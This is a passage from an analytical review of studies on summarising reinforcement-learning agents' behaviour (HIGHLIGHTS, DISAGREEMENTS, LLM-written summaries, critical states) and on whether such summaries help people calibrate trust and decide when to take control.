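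The test used Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping on floating logs. The best of the three agents scored about 110,000 points on average. Another, which was worse at seeing approaching cars, scored 55,000, and the third, which had half as much training, scored 50,000. The 74 participants chose the better agent in each pair. One group watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent, which selects states by the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. The other group watched DISAGREEMENTS summaries, which show both agents on the screen at once as they move apart from the same position.

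The HIGHLIGHTS group had a low success rate, even though the best agent scored about twice as much as either of the others. Some participants thought the best agent was indecisive, which Amitai and Amir trace to a single clip of the agent's frog jumping back and forth between logs. The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on all three pairs, with p-values of about 0.00002 for the two pairs that included the best agent and 0.018 for the other pair.

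Amitai and Amir had already confirmed in an earlier test that HIGHLIGHTS summaries help people compare Frogger agents with very different levels of skill, so the game itself wasn't the problem. But the later experiment doesn't separate the improvement due to selecting disagreements from the improvement due to showing both agents in the same situation. A fairer test of the selection rule would start both agents from each high-gap state and show the results together.

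In a second experiment, 45 people used both methods to judge how motorway agents differed, for example which one gave higher priority to keeping its distance from other cars. Participants did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS on one of two pairs of agents (p = 0.014). This was mostly because one agent in that pair had learned to stay far from other cars, but its HIGHLIGHTS summary happened to show it only in the bottom lane, which the other agent was rewarded for using. On the other pair, participants did worse with DISAGREEMENTS on one question, though not significantly. The DISAGREEMENTS clips showed one agent driving fast in an empty lane, which made keeping its distance look like a lower priority than it was.

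With both methods, therefore, a few clips sometimes gave people a false impression of how an agent typically behaved. More clips would reduce this risk but take longer to watch. Few researchers have studied this kind of comparison, and Saulières lists only two works on it.

### Clips or a written summary?

A written summary can describe what an agent usually does over many runs, which five clips can't show. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, an earlier version of *From Actions to Words*, used a language model to write such summaries for seven agents in MiniGrid. The method has three steps:

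1. Record 50 runs of the agent. A simple program describes each observation and action in words, such as the position of a door and the fact that the agent turned left. It also records the rewards so far.
2. Give these descriptions to the language model GPT-4 Turbo, with an explanation of the task and instructions for writing a summary.
3. Generate ten summaries and convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Keep the one that is fifth closest to the average of the ten, as a compromise between very general summaries and very specific ones.

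Admoni and colleagues compared the written summaries with summaries by six reinforcement-learning experts and found substantial agreement and no significant invented claims. In a study with a larger group, participants preferred the written summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and were at least as good at identifying agents from the summaries as from the clips.

The text and video summaries contained different information, so this doesn't mean that text is always the better format. The language model received data from all 50 runs, including the rewards, so one of its summaries could report that an agent usually finished in 15 to 25 steps and often earned close to the maximum reward. A viewer would have to guess these figures from a few clips. A fairer comparison would add the same statistics to the clips.

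The agents also learned with PPO, which normally estimates state values but not action values. Calculating the gaps for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would therefore have required a separate estimate of action values or a substitute for them, and a poor one could have made the clips less useful.

A weakness of written summaries is that they depend on the program that turns observations into words. Describing a state is fairly easy in MiniGrid, where it consists of a few objects on a grid. In traffic, the program might leave out that a pedestrian is looking at a phone, and the language model couldn't then include this detail, though a video would still show it. Newer models may write better summaries from the same data, however, since GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old.

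Some recent studies compare summaries with something other than clips. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), for example, compared summaries of cooperating agents with diagrams of each agent's most likely sequence of tasks in a study of 20 people.

### Which part of the method helps?

The experiments used different gap formulas, but they also used different games and rivals, so their results can't show which formula is best.

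| Study | Game | Gap | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and Amir | Pacman with up to 4 actions | Best-worst | First and random clips |
| Huber and colleagues | Atari Pacman with 9 actions | Best-second | Random clips |
| Septon and colleagues | Atari Pacman with 9 actions | Best-second | Random clips |
| Septon and colleagues | Motorway with 5 actions | Best-worst | Random clips |
| Amitai and Amir | Frogger with 4 actions, motorway with 5 | Best-second | Disagreements between agents |

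A direct test would use the same recordings and the same rule for variety, and change only the formula. It should include the best-mean gap, which none of these studies tried.

Random clips are also a weak baseline. In both Atari studies, the gap-based summaries avoided similar states while the random ones were a uniform sample, so some of the advantage could come from variety instead of importance. The second experiment by Amir and Amir is the clearest evidence that importance helps by itself, because basic HIGHLIGHTS had no rule for variety and still beat random clips.

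A stronger baseline would show moments when the score changes sharply or the agent loses a life. Participants often based their choices on seeing Pacman eat a ghost or get caught, and a program can find these events without action values. If such clips worked as well as gap-based ones, the gap would add little in games with obvious rewards and penalties. It could still be useful for finding narrow escapes, which don't change the score.

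Nearly all the participants in the clip studies were online workers judging simple games, and no experiment had more than four agents. Pacman is unusually easy to judge, because most people know the game and can recognise a good move. Someone watching an agent recommend medical treatment might see the most important decision in the recording and not know whether it was right. Huber and colleagues planned studies in healthcare to check whether their results hold outside simulated games.

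## Do critical states help people trust an agent to the right degree?

In a driving study, people who had seen the critical states of two policies were more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. But they were less inclined than people who had seen ordinary driving to take control from either policy, even though both policies still crashed. In a second experiment, people reacted strongly when an agent took a wrong action in a critical state, but did not clearly react when a critical state was missing.

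### What appropriate trust means

Trust is well calibrated when a person relies on an agent in situations it can handle and steps in when it can't. Someone who trusts a self-driving car too little keeps grabbing the wheel and loses most of the benefit of self-driving, while someone who trusts it too much may not take over when the car enters a situation it never learned to handle.

A simple calculation shows why critical states matter for this. Suppose the agent would take a wrong action with probability p and the person with probability q. A wrong action loses L, and taking control costs c in effort and interruption. Taking control is then worthwhile if:

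(p − q) × L > c

In the delivery robot example, let q = 1%, c = 2 and L equal the best-worst gap. At the stair edge, where the gap is 100, a supervisor should take over if the robot goes wrong more than 3% of the time. At the narrow door, where the gap is 10, the threshold is 21%. On the open floor, where the gap is 0.5, taking over is never worthwhile. A supervisor therefore needs to know the robot's reliability much more precisely at the stairs than anywhere else.

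### Comparing the agent's critical states with one's own

Huang and colleagues assume that the viewer knows the task well and has their own idea of which states are critical. The viewer can compare the agent's critical states with their own by watching what the agent does in the states it treats as critical. Software can't make this comparison, because nobody has a list of the viewer's critical states.

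A false positive is a state that the agent treats as critical when it isn't. For example, a car might treat slowing down as critical when there is plenty of space ahead. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent has misunderstood something fundamental about the task, although they consider it the mildest of the possible errors.

False positives can also have more harmless causes, such as value estimates that are too low for actions the agent has hardly tried. The selection rule can create them too. If only 4% of the states in a recording really are critical, the driving study's 10% cut-off makes at least 60% of the selected states false positives, however well the agent understands the task.

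A missing critical state, or false negative, is more worrying than a false positive. If a car doesn't treat a red light as critical, it has no strong preference for stopping. After maximum-entropy training, it might choose its actions there almost at random.

The agent can also correctly identify a state as critical and still take the wrong action. This error is the easiest to notice because the action appears on screen.

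Huang and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a car that treats three situations as critical: a red light, a pedestrian on a crosswalk and an empty crosswalk. One viewer decides not to ride because there is no reason to stop at an empty crosswalk. Another is willing to ride but plans to watch for pedestrians who cross elsewhere, since the car's critical states include no such pedestrians.

Once the agent is running under supervision, Huang and colleagues distinguish three cases:

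- If the viewer doesn't consider the current state critical, they can leave the agent alone, because they don't mind which action it takes.
- If both the viewer and the agent treat the state as critical, the viewer can also leave it alone, because they have already seen and approved what it does in such states.
- If only the viewer considers the state critical, they should take control immediately.

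A supervisor who hasn't seen the agent's critical states can't tell which dangers it has learned to handle, and so may intervene unnecessarily.

The advice to trust the agent when it and the viewer both treat a state as critical relies heavily on a few examples. If an agent handles ten independent examples of the same danger correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as 26% (the 95% confidence limit, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the robot fails less than 3% of the time at the stair edge, a viewer would have to see it succeed there 99 times in a row. Huang and colleagues, however, showed one state from each group of similar states.

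The three cases also leave out how well the person would do after taking control. If a passenger needs two seconds to react and the car has one second to brake, taking control won't help, even if the car doesn't treat the state as critical.

### Can viewers work out what is missing?

To find a missing critical state, a viewer has to work out from a few examples how the agent would behave elsewhere. Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same two experiments, describes this as a problem of inference. The viewer doesn't know the parameters θ of the agent's policy and updates their beliefs after seeing actions a₁, a₂, … in states s₁, s₂, …:

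P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(a₁ | s₁, θ) × P(a₂ | s₂, θ) × …

A large neural network can represent almost any combination of actions, so an example shows only what the policy does in one state. Huang addresses this by telling viewers that the robot treats only the states shown, and similar ones, as critical. Viewers can then infer that it has no strong preference among actions in any other state.

This works only if people and the network group states in the same way, which the thesis assumes. The car that stops at empty crosswalks shows how the assumption can fail. Its network may respond mainly to the stripes on the road and so treat a crosswalk much the same with or without a pedestrian. A person would be more likely to group pedestrians together, wherever they cross. After seeing the car stop for someone on a crosswalk, that person might expect it to stop for someone crossing elsewhere,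 even though it has no strong preference there.

In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) studied two ways people might generalise from examples of an agent's behaviour. In imitation learning, a viewer expects the agent to do what it did in similar states. In inverse reinforcement learning, a viewer infers what the agent is trying to achieve, then works out what it would do next.

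Lage and colleagues showed 147 participants a summary of an agent that either moved through a grid or chose drugs in a simulation of HIV treatment, with the medical names disguised. The participants then predicted the agent's actions in states outside the summary. The study found that people reasoned differently in different contexts, and that summaries designed for the way they reasoned could improve their predictions.

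When critical states are missing, a viewer who reasons by similarity may notice that none of the examples resembles a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. A viewer who instead infers that the car's goal is to avoid hitting people will probably assume it would stop there too, and so not notice the problem.

Even a viewer who notices that a situation is missing can't be sure why. The agent may not treat it as critical, or the summary may have had no room for it. The situation may not have come up during the recording, may have fallen just below the 10% cut-off, or may have ended up in a group with a more critical state.

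Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach puts a lot of responsibility on the viewer. They suggest modelling how people generalise and showing additional states, critical or not, to correct their mistakes. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) similarly starts with what the viewer believes about the agent's reward and selects the demonstrations that should do most to correct this belief. However, it assumes that viewers infer rewards, which people may not always do.

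*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) reports a study of whether explaining examples to oneself, or seeing erroneous ones, affects how well people generalise from a robot's behaviour. Participants learned the policies of two simulated robots and then predicted what the robots would do in unfamiliar environments. One of the robots was a taxi that delivered packages, preferred routes with recharge stations and avoided mud.

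### Reactions to errors in Pong

Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to each kind of error in Pong, where a player has to hit a ball past an opponent's paddle. They recruited 72 people online and divided them among six conditions, with about 12 in each.

Participants first looked at six positions in the game and said whether it was critical to take a particular action. They agreed that only two of them were critical, both with the ball about to reach the player's paddle. Five of the groups then saw a set of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand:

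- The correct set contained no errors.
- One set lacked a state in which the paddle had to move up at once.
- Two sets included a state that wasn't critical, one a mild case and the other a clear one.
- One set showed the paddle making the wrong move in a critical state.

The sixth group saw no critical states and learned only that the policy won 95% of the time. Everyone then looked at the original six positions again and said whether they would take control in each.

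Because each set contained at most one error, the researchers could see how that error affected people. But the sets didn't come from a trained agent, so the experiment doesn't test either the action-value gap or policy entropy as a way of finding critical states.

People who saw the wrong move trusted the robot much less than people who saw the correct set. They were also less willing to deploy it and more likely to think it needed their help (p < 0.0001 for all three). They were more likely to take control in one of the two critical positions (p = 0.05) and in another position that was only weakly critical (p < 0.01).

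Missing and surplus critical states had no significant effect on people's answers to the questions about trust. People who saw these errors took control somewhat more often, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.11). With 12 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. It shows that people react less strongly to these errors than to an obvious mistake, but not that they ignore them.

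Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple. Viewers who saw the paddle return one ball may have assumed it could return another. Many participants in Frost and colleagues' study generalised from success in the same way.

Almost half of the people who saw the correct set said they would take control in a critical position, even though they had seen the policy act correctly in a similar one. As a group, people who saw the correct set still tended to take control less often than those who knew only the win rate.

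These takeovers were unnecessary by Huang and colleagues' standard. But participants were answering a hypothetical question, and there was no penalty for taking control, so c = 0 in the earlier formula. Taking over then makes sense for anyone who thinks they are even slightly better than the policy. A small penalty for each takeover would have made it clearer how much people trusted the policy.

### Choosing when to take control of a car

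The second experiment used two policies that Huang and colleagues had trained to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated motorway. On average, the policy trained for 10,000 iterations crashed once every 700 steps, and the one trained for 3,000 iterations crashed once every 640. Some crashes were unavoidable because the policies could steer but not brake.

At these rates, the better policy would crash about 14 times in 10,000 steps of driving and the worse one about 16 times. If crashes are independent, each policy would have to drive roughly 670,000 steps before the expected difference reached twice its standard error. The policies differed more clearly in a few simple traffic scenarios that the better one had learned to handle and the worse one had not.

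The 60 participants formed three groups. One group watched a minute of driving by each policy, another saw how each policy acted in random states, and the third saw ten critical states for each policy. Participants then looked at nine traffic situations, seven of them critical, and rated how likely they would be to take control from each policy.

People who had seen the critical states were more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). In the other two groups, the difference was not significant.

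People who had seen critical states tended to report more trust in the better policy, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They did agree significantly more with the better policy about which states were crucial (p = 0.01).

Huang and colleagues selected these critical states by the best-mean gap over 200 steering actions, so their study doesn't test the entropy criterion. Frost and colleagues selected examples by low entropy but didn't measure trust.

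The result for takeovers may also be less certain than its p-value suggests. Each of the 60 people rated two policies in seven critical situations, giving 840 ratings. The reported test has 777 degrees of freedom, so it seems to treat a person's ratings as independent after adjusting for how cautious that person is overall. But people probably also differ in how strongly they distinguish between the policies, and ignoring this can make the p-value too small.

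The test also combined all seven critical situations, including two in which the worse policy failed and the better one succeeded. Ideally, people would have taken control from the worse policy in these two and left it alone wherever it could succeed. The combined result doesn't show whether they did this or were more cautious about the worse policy everywhere. General caution would help someone choose between two cars, but it wouldn't help a passenger decide when to take control.

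It is also unclear what made people more cautious. The worse policy's critical states included at least two false positives and generally showed simpler traffic. False positives had no significant effect in the Pong experiment, but each participant there saw only one set of states. People in the driving experiment saw both policies, and comparing them may have made the worse policy's odd choices stand out.

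### When a summary builds too much trust

For both policies, people who had seen critical states were less likely to take control across the seven critical situations than people in the other two groups. Huang and colleagues present this as a benefit because the summaries built trust while still helping people distinguish between the policies.

This extra trust may have been justified for the better policy, but it could be dangerous for the worse one, since people would have been right to take control in at least two of the seven situations. Someone could correctly trust the worse policy less than the better one and still trust it too much.

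Critical states can create this problem even if viewers interpret every clip correctly, because the agent's own estimates determine which states the summary shows. Suppose the delivery robot can meet 20 equally common kinds of danger. It treats 15 of them as critical and acts correctly in 14 of those. It has never learned that the other five are dangerous, so it acts correctly there only half the time. A summary showing each of the 15 once would suggest a success rate of 93%, while the true rate is 82.5%. A longer summary would have the same bias, because the five unrecognised dangers would still be missing.

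Adding states chosen without using the agent's estimates would reduce this bias. *Explaining robot policies* (2021), a follow-up by Huang and colleagues, combined critical states with examples from places the robot doesn't normally visit. It reports that critical states help people understand a policy faster when there are many possible states, and that examples from unusual places are more effective when the robot will work in conditions that differ from its training.

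Huang and colleagues leave open what to do about a policy that performs very well but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect that it would fail outside its training conditions and shouldn't be trusted. This is plausible, but false positives can have harmless causes, so it would be reasonable to test such a policy in new conditions before rejecting it.

### Trust when the decision has consequences

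*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) measured trust with a decision that affected people's pay. The 280 participants corrected the mistakes of an agent that collected coloured balls in a grid while avoiding lava. After each round of corrections, the software proposed a new policy from a set trained in advance, and most participants could accept or reject it.

To help them decide, some participants saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given their corrections. Others saw them on a random board, or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group learned only that the agent had changed and had to accept the new policy.

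When an update made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose the better policy 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected did so 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, probably because they expected their own corrections to help.

After five rounds, participants decided whether they or the agent would play the next game, with a bonus that depended on the score. Among those who had seen the largest differences, people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than people who played themselves (p = 0.006), as they should if trust is well calibrated. The other groups showed no such difference. But all the groups that saw demonstrations were about equally satisfied with them, so asking people whether an explanation was helpful wouldn't have shown which one worked best.

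Solomon and colleagues' method compares complete runs of two policies rather than critical states, and it requires a reward function that reflects what the person wants. The same kind of paid decision could still test whether people who have seen an agent's critical states rely on the agent only when they should.

Such a test would ideally use a physical robot. Qian and Unhelkar pointed out in 2024 that research on policy summaries had mostly used simulated ones. Someone judging a simulated car can't be hurt in a crash, and might take control much sooner as a passenger in a real one.
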